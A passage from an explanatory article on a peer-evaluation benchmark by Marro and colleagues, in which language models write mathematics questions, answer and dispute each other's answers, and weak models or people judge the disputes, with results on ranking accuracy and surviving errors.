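4. The question's author accepts that answer or points to a specific error or gap.
5. Other models judge the objection. If they don't all agree, a person decides whether that one objection is right.

The question's difficulty then comes from the results. The chance that a model answers successfully is

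$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta-\alpha-\delta)}}$$

where *β* is the answering model's strength, *α* is how hard the author's questions usually are, and *δ* is how much this question differs from the author's usual level.

Marro and colleagues tried the procedure with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, which wrote 352 questions across 44 areas of mathematics. People with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours settling disputes. The resulting ranking was close to the models' ranking on existing mathematics competitions, with a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.85. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because the eight models differ so much in ability that most reasonable methods would rank them roughly correctly.

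No experiment can yet directly test whether people could judge disputes between models far more capable than they are. As a substitute, Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with weak models. The ranking barely changed, even with GPT-3.5 as the judge. This suggests that a judge can settle a narrow dispute without being able to solve the problem, at least when the critics have found the right error to dispute.

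Wrong answers can still survive if no critic finds the error. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and judged that 160 pairs contradicted each other. If the question is sound, at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The contradiction rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. But checking for contradictions would not reveal a mistake that two strong models share, or an ambiguity that every model resolves in the same way.

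The method works only where errors can be pinpointed, as in mathematics and programming. When better critics become available, the makers can run them on the stored questions and answers and discard any question the critics find faulty.
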